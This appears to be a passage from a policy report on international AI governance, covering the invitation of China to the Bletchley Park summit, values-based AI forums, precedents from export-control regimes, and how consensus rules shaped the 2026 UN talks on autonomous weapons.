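Jonathan Berry, the British minister for AI, responded to the concern about secrets by saying that the talks would cover safety and not technical advances, which Britain would share only with allies, according to City AM's *UK minister*. Garfinkel and Heim raised a more likely problem, that people speak less freely with a rival in the room. They thought smaller side meetings would partly solve it.

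### The Bletchley Park invitation

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023. Britain at first suggested that only like-minded governments would attend, but by August the Japanese newspaper Nikkei was reporting that Britain wanted to invite China. Japan told Britain that it would not support this, according to Global Times' account of the Nikkei report. Japan thought it too early to bring China into top-level discussions because the G7 had not yet agreed on its own approach, which Japan, as that year's chair, hoped to lead. Nikkei also mentioned proposals for separate meetings, including one for G7 leaders only. Cui suspected that Japan wanted to be the only Asian country with a voice on the subject. By September, according to Air Street Press, the United States and the EU reportedly objected too, and China was likely to attend only "in some capacity".

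On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) confirmed in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain had invited China, because a serious strategy had at least to try to engage every leading AI power. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote, in a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person expected it to abide by anything agreed at the summit.

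Sunak could not be sure that China would come. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on advanced chips, and a day later President Xi launched a Chinese initiative on AI governance that opposed technological barriers. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) said a late withdrawal was possible. It also noted that several G7 leaders would not attend, which made China's presence more valuable to Britain.

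China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, at the opening session on 1 November. China joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the Bletchley declaration on AI risks. In his speech, Wu defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop the technology, which Drexel took as a reference to American chip controls.

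The second day was for a smaller group. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as participants, along with ten company names. China is not on the list. The participants agreed to work together on testing new models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society, and to share results with other countries where this was safe. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had already said that China might not be suited to some sessions among like-minded countries.

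China's science ministry said on 3 November that Wu had been at the ministerial meeting on that second day, though accounts of the summit often leave China out of it. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reported that he had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. His junior rank may have been one reason he was not in the photograph. Britain would not discuss individual countries' participation, and the Chinese ministry would not explain why China had not backed the agreement on testing. Britain therefore seems to have let China attend the meeting while keeping it off the public list and out of the agreement.

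Britain and China both got much of what they wanted. Britain had a declaration signed by both the United States and China, and a promise from every country present to nominate experts to an international scientific report. Some people had opposed inviting China, and others had predicted that it would never sign. "Both were wrong," Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, judged that he appeared to have ridden out the controversy at home. China got a prominent platform and a place among the founders of the summit series, and gave up very little, because the declaration was not binding. Britain's allies had objected to the invitation, but Japan, the EU and the American vice-president all attended, and the allies got an agreement on testing that did not include China. State surveillance and military AI had little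 place in the programme, but China's presence can't fully explain this, because Britain had chosen to focus the summit on the most advanced models before it settled the guest list.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also signed the declaration, and their attendance caused far less protest than China's. This suggests that China's power, more than its political system alone, made its invitation difficult, although critics such as Truss spoke of freedom and democracy.

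### What has followed since 2023

South Korea and Britain kept the two-tier arrangement for the Seoul summit of May 2024. They invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes, and China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement. The leaders' session again brought together the G7 countries, the EU, South Korea and Singapore. France was more welcoming in Paris in 2025, where a Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, attended as Xi's special representative. In his speech there, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned other countries against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. But the United States also disliked what the summit's declaration said, so China's presence alone can't explain the American refusal to sign.

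Japan repeated its objection in late 2025, when President Macron was reported to be thinking of inviting Xi to the following year's G7 summit at Evian. The Japanese foreign minister responded that Japan valued the unity of a group with shared values and strategic interests, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Wary of Potential G-7 Summit Invite to China* (2025). This objection is stronger for the G7 than it was for Bletchley, because being few and friendly helps the G7's members speak candidly.

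Invited countries, like hosts, now face pressure. ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 signatories a month after its founding, and that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries they could not belong to both camps. If the United States holds to that position, a host that wants both powers to attend will have to persuade the other invited countries that attending doesn't mean taking a side.

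### Clubs with a values test

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which a group of mostly wealthy countries launched in 2020 to support responsible uses of AI, has the clearest values test among AI forums. Its founding statement ties the work to human rights and its members' shared democratic values, so a government that joins is claiming to hold those values. The test leaves room for judgement, since Singapore, which one party has governed since independence, was a founding member. China has never joined. In 2024 the partnership merged its work with that of the OECD.

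China is also absent from the network of government institutes that test AI systems, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026), Britain's institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China set up a counterpart to these institutes in February 2025, so it now has a body that could take part. The narrower new name might make Chinese participation easier to defend, since measurement sounds less political than safety, but the network's members also handle methods they would hesitate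 to give a rival.

Guey and colleagues, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also used their set of fifteen AI instruments and institutions to measure how entry tests relate to aims. Working from public documents in June 2026, they gave each a breadth between 0, for a narrow club, and 1, for a body open to every state. They then scored how strongly each document emphasises certain principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1 per principle, and combined five of them:

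orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Instrument or institution | Entry test | Breadth | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Shared values | 0.30 | −1.5 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| Bletchley summit | Club, no values test | 0.60 | −1.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club, no values test | 0.40 | +2.0 |
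| UN Global Dialogue and panel | Open to every state | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to every state | 1.00 | +2.0 |

The four bodies with a values test average −1.25, and the four open to every state average about +1.1. Guey and colleagues conclude that institutions that screen members for values lean towards rights and safety, while open ones are more likely to stress sovereignty and development. They consider the Shanghai organisation unusual because it combines open membership with a development agenda.

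The pattern rests on very few cases. Across all fifteen, the correlation between breadth and orientation is about 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Without the two Chinese initiatives, it falls to about 0.26, and the average orientation score for open bodies falls to +0.5. The formula also adds three principles but subtracts only two, so a document that stressed all five equally would score +1 and appear to favour sovereignty and development. The coding depends on the researchers' judgement, and no second team has checked it. For the Shanghai organisation, the researchers had only its founders' stated plans to code.

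They made predictions that others can check. One was that the Shanghai organisation would share few members with the Global Partnership on AI. According to AI Central, the first 29 signatories include Brazil and Serbia, which both belong to the partnership, and Kenya, which belongs to the testing network. Three countries out of 29 don't refute the prediction, but they show that some governments are content to join both kinds of body. The researchers also predicted that the membership would lean towards developing countries, and this has held up well so far. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found no major Western democracy among the founders.

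### How export-control regimes dealt with rivals

Governments have faced the same choice over exports of military technology for more than seventy years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), a Western group, began work in Paris in 1950 to keep such technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. It eventually had 17 members, made up of the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members drew up common lists of weapons, nuclear items and civilian goods with military uses, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to a communist country. They accepted these limits because they had a common adversary. Even so, in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by supplying the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling equipment, which American officials said helped it build quieter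 submarines.

COCOM lost its adversary when the Cold War ended. Its members closed it in March 1994 and negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, that would include Russia. Before Russia joined, the United States pressed it to limit its arms sales to Iran. The arrangement started work in 1996 with 33 states. Its members still agree common control lists by consensus, but they gave up the veto over one another's sales. Each government decides what to license and tells the others about some of its refusals. Wider membership came with weaker commitments in this case, although the loss of a shared enemy might have ended the veto even if all the members had been Western.

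Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the consensus rule a serious problem. Most of the other members were trying to cut off Russia's supply of chips and machine tools, yet Russia could still block any addition to the lists, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Members kept making modest revisions, but proposals on fast-moving subjects such as quantum computing stalled, and Western governments blamed Russia. Because the talks are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many proposals Russia blocked or how many would have failed anyway.

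Like-minded members worked around the obstruction by agreeing on new controls among themselves and putting them into national law. Spain, France, Britain and Canada adopted similar controls on quantum computers and some chip technologies in 2023 and 2024. The United States published its own in September 2024 and waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules, which gave other governments a commercial reason to match them. In 2025 the EU added such items to its common list. These governments had partly recreated the old grouping without leaving Wassenaar. This approach brought delay and uneven coverage, since members outside the smaller group had no duty to follow.

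The Missile Technology Control Regime has never admitted China. The G7 countries created the regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. China promised in 1992 to observe its guidelines, issued a national control list similar to the regime's in 2002 and applied to join in 2004. Admission requires consensus, which the members did not reach, mainly because the United States doubted that China was controlling its companies' missile exports. The hope of joining may have encouraged China to issue its list, but American sanctions on Chinese companies gave it another reason to do so.

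In the same year, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets rules for nuclear exports, let China in. China later supplied Pakistan with more reactors over other members' objections, arguing that an earlier deal covered them. It has also used the group's consensus rule to keep India out. Admitting China didn't end the doubts about its compliance, and it gave China a veto over later applicants. India joined the missile regime in 2016 and could now block China there, so a host that expects to admit more states should consider the order in which they join.

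### Options between admission and exclusion

A host doesn't have to choose between full membership and a closed door.

| Option | How it works | Conditions that favour it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability criteria | The host invites every state above a published threshold, such as computing power | The danger depends on the least careful developer | Leaves out most poorer states |
| Tiered attendance | All guests join general sessions, and a smaller group handles sensitive work | The subjects are easy to separate | Guests in the lower tier may resent it |
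| Observers | A state attends and may speak, but has no part in decisions | Members want contact but fear obstruction | Offers little to a major power |
| Club first, accession later | A core group sets rules, and others join when they meet them | A willing core exists and delay does little harm | Latecomers didn't write the rules, and members can block them |

A host that invites states based on their capability can include a rival without approving of its government, which avoids some of the argument about values. The host can also explain its guest list better than by calling the guests "like-minded". But the capability threshold has to suit the danger. A test based on supercomputers would bring in the United States and China but would help little against criminals who use downloadable models. Letting a rival join later works best where the benefits of membership, such as easier trade,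 grow as more states join. It suits AI badly if the most dangerous systems appear before the rival joins.

Switzerland has offered to host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. It belongs to neither the G7 nor the testing network, so it has less reason than Britain had to arrange its programme around an allied session. It could invite the United States and China to the general meetings on equal terms, and hold a separate session on incidents and loss of control for the states with the most advanced developers. The testing network could meet elsewhere that week under its own name. This would protect sensitive methods just as well as Bletchley's second day did, and the host would not have to explain who attended. Observer status might suit Russia. It did not sign at Bletchley and has far less computing power than the United States or China, but its views on military uses matter.

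The plan depends on whether the United States will attend alongside China. If it refused, the Swiss would have to choose between the two, and judging by computing power alone, they would choose the United States. The choice would be closer if American officials meant to attend but sign nothing, as they did in Paris, while China was ready to commit to reporting accidents. If a danger could start with either country's developers, a meeting with only one of the two governments would not cover the other's developers. The host might do better to leave that subject to the two governments' own talks and use the summit for work that other states can finish without them.

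## Choosing how decisions are made

After deciding whom to invite, a host must choose how the forum will make decisions. A rival state may refuse to attend if the others can outvote it, but if it can block every decision, the forum may achieve little. Western governments say Russia has blocked decisions on the Wassenaar control lists in this way. On AI, governments have tested this choice most thoroughly in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once activated. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

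### How one objection delays or weakens a decision

Consensus favours states that are content with the status quo. Suppose most states want rules with a strictness of 8, on a scale where 0 means no new rules, and one state will accept 2 at most. A majority vote would produce 8. Under consensus, any text between 0 and 2 could pass, and the result within that range depends on which side is more afraid of ending the talks without a text. Usually that is the side that wants the rules, because its opponents can accept having none. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" on the last scheduled day of the 2026 talks.

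Such a state rarely has to reject a proposal outright. It can first object to the agenda, which also needs consensus. The formal meeting can't start until the participants adopt an agenda, so a five-day conference may lose a day or more before discussion of weapons begins.

Disputes over procedure have a similar effect, and they let the objecting state avoid defending its position on the weapons themselves. In 2022 Russia complained that sanctions and travel restrictions discriminated against its diplomats. Germany replied that Russia had chosen not to send anyone from Moscow, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2*, the newsletter of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Russia then objected to the participation of observers at the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings, and the 2024 meeting took place only in informal mode (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal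 Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The disputes also make chairing the talks unattractive. Before the 2026 conference, Reaching Critical Will reported that it seemed hard to find a delegation willing to chair it.

Once there is a draft text, a state can object to single words. According to SIPRI, the CCW's expert group had long discussions about the word "lethal", which most states wanted to delete from the description of the weapons, while China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it. Keeping the word could leave out systems designed to disable equipment or injure people. In September 2026 the group adopted a report after Russia, the United States and others demanded changes to widely supported passages. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or the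 need for systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

Even then, states that agree on a text may disagree about its purpose. In a statement on the report, Türkiye said that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

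The last method is to let time run out. In an earlier session of the expert group, the chair produced a new draft at 17:15 on the final Friday, less than an hour before the session was formally due to end. The draft no longer had the sections on prohibitions and regulations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says that delegates then argued mostly about how to gain more time, and moved to a room without interpreters or recording. Late drafts force supporters of strong rules to choose between a poor text and none, because there is no time to write a better one.

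### Why states accept the rule

Governments accept these drawbacks because consensus keeps the states whose conduct matters in the talks. No military power will readily let a majority of other countries decide which weapons it may use. A state that can't be outvoted on its own security has less reason to stay away, and a text it chose not to block is more likely to affect what it does.

The CCW has worked this way at least once. In 1995 its parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined the ban. The three countries had few such weapons to give up, which probably made agreement easier. In 2003 the parties added another binding protocol, on unexploded munitions, so it is slightly unfair to say, as critics often do, that the convention has produced no law for thirty years.

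On landmines, by contrast, governments frustrated by the CCW negotiated a separate ban in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Even so, the United States stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile for a time, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes. But in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty, because they feared an attack by Russia, which was not bound by it.

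### Thirteen years of talks

Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014 and set up the expert group in 2016. By 2019, 30 states wanted a ban, but the parties agreed instead to spend two more years on a "normative and operational framework", according to Human Rights Watch's *Ringing the Alarm on Killer Robots* (2019). In 2021 the group could not agree on any recommendations, and the Sixth Review Conference, the CCW's five-yearly stocktaking, ended without a decision to negotiate. Seven states opposed binding talks that year, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021): Japan, the United States, Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel. Five of them were the United States and its allies, so the dispute did not divide democracies from autocracies.

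In 2023 the parties gave the expert group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase postponed deciding whether the instrument would be binding. During one week of talks in March 2026, near the end of the mandate, the number of states that wanted to start negotiating from the group's draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its report on 4 September and left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference in November.

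### The Review Conference of November 2026

On Monday 16 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the conference in a video message to move towards a binding treaty. Russia then blocked the agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the EU and campaign groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. It wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reported, but the conference decides by consensus, so Russia could block the agenda alone. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, halted proceedings before noon and ordered informal consultations, but six hours later he was still looking for a solution.

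The consultations continued behind closed doors on Tuesday. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that the dispute forced several formal meetings to be cancelled before the final night, and that delegates held most of the week's discussions in informal sessions. They still made their positions known. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations before the conference began. A clear majority came to support negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. The United States proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines.

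On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft final report, including to passages unrelated to the main dispute, according to Inshe TV, a Ukrainian outlet that relayed a Euronews report. By that evening, every operative part of the majority's proposal was in square brackets, which mark wording that someone has not accepted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

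| When | Wording under discussion | What it would have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty, with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Either a treaty or more discussion |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" | Mostly a restatement of existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
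| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements | Some binding content, in a form not yet settled |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Negotiations, with the legal status left open |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Work on a text, with neither its content nor its status settled |

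The talks were due to end at 18:00 on Friday. Russia kept taking the floor with small amendments, and as the deadline approached, Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni. The delegates then had to move from the assembly hall to a smaller room upstairs because technicians were preparing the hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, drawing on reports from the news agency AFP, describes a group of 15 delegates conferring on a staircase. According to talk in the corridors, the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow that would let him agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Such a claim is hard to test and useful to a negotiator, because others can't argue him into a concession he has no authority to make.

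The compromise came at about 4:30 on Saturday morning. Treaty supporters had made repeated concessions, and Russia had asked for more each time. Løvold belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his reading of motives calls for some caution. But AFP also saw a draft that contained the "framework protocol", and Reuters saw one that postponed binding rules.

The final text gives an expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The procedural dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the rest of the convention, as it was supposed to do. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said she was disappointed by this at a time of growing civilian casualties, according to Anews.

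### Who objected to what

Russia's objections went furthest. Russia blocked the agenda and rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", even in a text that left the legal status open. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations.

The United States objected to binding rules in any forum, but diplomats who took part in the conference said its delegates had looked for a text that everyone could accept, while Russia had obstructed deliberately and in bad faith. The Guardian reported their accounts in an article relayed by the Romanian outlet Antena 3 in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*. Without Russia, the conference might well have agreed to "negotiate" something, but probably not a treaty, since the United States had voted against negotiations at the General Assembly a month earlier and Israel also opposed binding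 rules.

When one state openly obstructs a decision, others that agree with it can keep quiet and avoid explaining their position. Meyer told reporters that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. He did not name them, and outsiders can't easily check for silent agreement.

China's position is unclear. The Guardian counted it among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, yet it abstained at the General Assembly. In 2021 it said it did not oppose binding measures, provided that states first agreed on definitions. Delegates have argued for a long time about one adjective, so that condition could postpone the measures indefinitely.

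Accounts of the European position also conflict. WGCU lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Guardian's report lists both countries among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, but it also says that European and NATO countries were open to a protocol. France had proposed a mix of binding and non-binding measures, which may explain why reporters placed it on both sides.

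### Competing verdicts

Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", while accepting that people could see it less favourably. She pointed out that a binding instrument was still possible, and asked governments to start work on the strongest one they could get. Thöni was pleased that, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties had agreed to produce an instrument at all.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and spoke of a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner who founded Lex International, said the decision meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes another campaigner who called it a "nothing burger".

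The old and new mandates are a better guide to how much changed than either side's assessment. Thöni had presided over the result and Nakamitsu, as a UN official, wants states to keep using UN bodies, so both had reasons to be generous. The campaigners had reasons to be harsh, because they want states to take the subject elsewhere. Since 2023 the group's task had been to list elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. Now it has to write the instrument and say what its nature should be, by a set date. That is progress, but not much for three years' work. Every later decision still needs consensus, so any party can stop the instrument from becoming a protocol in 2028.

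### Voting in the General Assembly

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, adopted a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The same question held up the CCW for a week in November.

The Assembly has also voted on AI outside the military field. It created the UN's scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, but when it appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States objected that the UN was exceeding its role. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

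| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban treaty, 1996 | 158 | 3 | 5 | India, Bhutan, Libya |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | 154 | 3 | 23 | Iran, North Korea, Syria |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Members of the AI scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | United States, Paraguay |
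| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 (First Committee) | 163 | 5 | 9 | United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel, North Korea |

Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) gives the count for December 2024. By the 2026 vote, support had fallen by only three votes but the United States had joined the opponents, so the size of a majority may reveal little.

A vote works when the majority can carry out the decision by itself. The scientific panel needs experts, some money and published research, so it could start work over American objections, although it would know more if American companies and agencies helped it. Autonomous weapons are harder to deal with by vote, because the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and even if it adopted a treaty, the treaty would bind only the states that joined. Three of the five states that voted against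 in October are important producers of advanced weapons, and China, also an important producer, abstained. A vote can't make any of these four states change a weapons programme or open it to inspectors.

A treaty can still indirectly affect states that don't join. It may discourage banks and suppliers in member states from dealing with the makers of a banned weapon, and it gives campaigners a standard to cite when they press governments outside the treaty. These effects take years and are likely to be weaker for software, which states can develop at home and hide more easily than landmines.

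### Older forums that faced the same choice

The Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva with 65 members, has had the longest deadlock. In 1992 it completed the convention banning chemical weapons. In 1996 India blocked agreement on a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so Australia and other supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by the vote shown in the table. The conference has not completed a treaty since.

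One reason is that its members have to agree on a new programme of work every year, which gives each of them a new chance to stop work from starting. In May 2009 they agreed on a programme that included talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, but Pakistan then refused to let those talks begin. Pakistan feared that a halt would preserve India's larger capacity for making bombs, and no rewording of the programme would have removed this worry about relative gains.

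The test ban's later history also shows that a vote may settle little. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Of these, India has never signed, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified. Yet in the quarter-century after 1998, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon. The treaty may have contributed to that restraint, and so may the data that the established nuclear powers already had from hundreds of earlier tests.

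The Arms Trade Treaty, which requires governments to assess whether weapons they export would contribute to atrocities, took a similar route more quickly. A first conference failed in July 2012, when the United States asked for more time and other governments followed. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus. Five days later, the treaty's supporters got the General Assembly to adopt the same text. Russia, China and India, all large buyers or sellers of arms, abstained. The treaty took effect in December 2014. China joined in 2020, but Russia has not, and the United States signed and then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. States had weakened the text to win consensus, and those concessions stayed in the treaty even though consensus failed. A conference that expects to end in a vote can avoid some of this weakening by deciding in advance which concessions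 it will withdraw if consensus fails.

Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted to give it a new power despite opposition from members including Russia, Iran and Syria. In 2017 Russia had used its veto in the Security Council to end a joint investigation that named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Britain then proposed that the organisation's own staff identify the attackers. In June 2018 the members agreed by 82 votes to 24, above the required two-thirds. The new team published its first findings in April 2020 and held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in 2017. Syria had refused to admit the team, which relied instead on interviews, samples and other evidence from outside the country.

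This is the strongest precedent for voting over a great power's objection, and it depended on some unusual conditions. Russia and Syria had already accepted a treaty that provides for votes, so they could no longer insist on consensus. The staff could also do much of the work without the Syrian government's help. Voting left the organisation more divided. Members had normally approved its budget by consensus, but that November they had to vote on it, and it passed by 99 to 27.

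The UN's outer-space committee moved in the opposite direction, towards consensus. The General Assembly set up a first version with 18 members in 1958. The Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia refused to attend because they thought its membership favoured the West, and India and Egypt stayed away too. Without the Soviet Union, which had launched the first satellite, the committee could achieve little. The Assembly created a larger, permanent committee in 1959, but a further dispute about procedure kept it from meeting until late 1961. In March 1962 its chairman announced that it would try to reach agreement without voting, and it has worked by consensus ever since.

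Five treaties followed between 1967 and 1979, the first of which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. The consensus rule didn't prevent two hostile powers from accepting limits, at least when both wanted them and neither yet had nuclear weapons in space. The committee has produced no treaty since 1979, but its membership has grown from 24 to more than 100, and commercial and military interests in space have also grown, so the consensus rule may not be the main cause. In 1982 the General Assembly adopted principles on satellite television by a vote of 107 to 13 rather than by consensus, over the objections of the United States and other Western countries, and the main broadcasting states didn't regard themselves as bound.

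### Between consensus and voting

A forum can require consensus on substance and settle procedure by majority vote. At the Review Conference, where only Russia objected, this rule would have let the other parties adopt an agenda on Monday morning. The difficulty is deciding what counts as procedure. The choice of chair or the list of speakers may seem technical to most delegates but vital to one, and a state that loses several such votes can still retaliate by blocking consensus on substance. A host can reduce this risk by listing the procedural questions in the rules before a dispute arises.

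Another option is to seek consensus until a deadline and then vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if members can't agree on a matter of substance, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and keeps seeking agreement, after which a two-thirds majority can decide. The prospect of a vote gives an objecting state a reason to bargain, because it can't block the decision alone. But a majority that expects to win the vote has little reason to make concessions beforehand.

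In the law of the sea negotiations of 1973 to 1982, participants promised not to vote on substance until they had exhausted every effort at consensus. They eventually adopted the treaty by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it because of the rules on mining the deep seabed, and several other industrial countries abstained. These were the states whose companies could do the mining. The vote postponed concessions to them until 1994, when governments rewrote that part of the treaty to win them over. Germany and Britain then joined, but the United States still hasn't.

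Some forums relax consensus so that one state can't block a decision alone. In 1992 the members of Europe's main security conference, now the OSCE, decided that they could act without the consent of a state that had gravely broken its commitments, and they used this rule to suspend Yugoslavia. The rule fails if the state has an ally that will also object. Russia could have such an ally in the CCW, because Belarus is also a party and voted with Russia on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2026.

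Opt-outs let willing states go ahead while others decline some or all of the obligations. The CCW already allows a version of this, since its parties must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which. Russia could therefore have let the others negotiate a protocol and never joined it. It objected anyway, which suggests that it feared something other than being legally bound, perhaps the stigma that a treaty would attach to its weapons. The risk for other states is that if the leading producers all opt out, the agreement will mainly cover countries that had nothing to give up.

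An AI forum could use different decision rules for different tasks. Majority votes suit appointing experts, scheduling meetings and publishing reports. Commitments on a state's own weapons or most advanced models need that state's consent in any case, so a rule requiring it makes little difference, as long as the state can't also stop the others from reaching an agreement among themselves. A new forum should settle these rules before its first session, because they can be hard to change later. The CCW's parties could switch to voting only if every party, including Russia and the United States, allowed it.

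## Setting the agenda and drafting a text that rivals will accept

A forum's decision rule determines how many governments have to accept a text, and drafters usually settle the wording with those governments before the meeting opens. EU member states approved the statement of the Paris AI summit four days before the summit began in February 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A year later, they received a draft for the New Delhi summit eight days before it opened. That draft, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the final text only in minor spelling and grammar and in lacking the list of signatories. It was already labelled "revised", so governments had probably made their main objections earlier and in private. Outsiders can rarely see what states conceded to reach the text they signed.

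The agenda limits what a text can cover before drafting begins. India built the New Delhi summit around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and wider access to AI. Only one, trustworthy AI, was closely related to the dangers that Britain had made the focus of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit.

### The drafter's tools and what they cost

The easiest way to avoid a dispute over a subject is to leave it out of the text. The Bletchley declaration doesn't mention military AI or governments' surveillance of their own people. Leaving a subject out does little harm if another forum deals with it, as the REAIM summits do with military AI. But an omission can become a precedent. The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covers only civil uses of AI, and a note in it justifies this by pointing to the approach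 of earlier summits.

A drafter can also keep a subject but narrow it to dangers that every side fears. At Bletchley, Britain concentrated on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments that disagree about free speech can still agree that they don't want terrorists to make a pathogen. The drawback is that the text covers more ordinary systems, such as hiring software, only in general phrases. Narrowing also works badly when some states want to use the capability that others fear. Most governments want to stop criminals from using AI to break into networks, but many want their own agencies to be able to do it.

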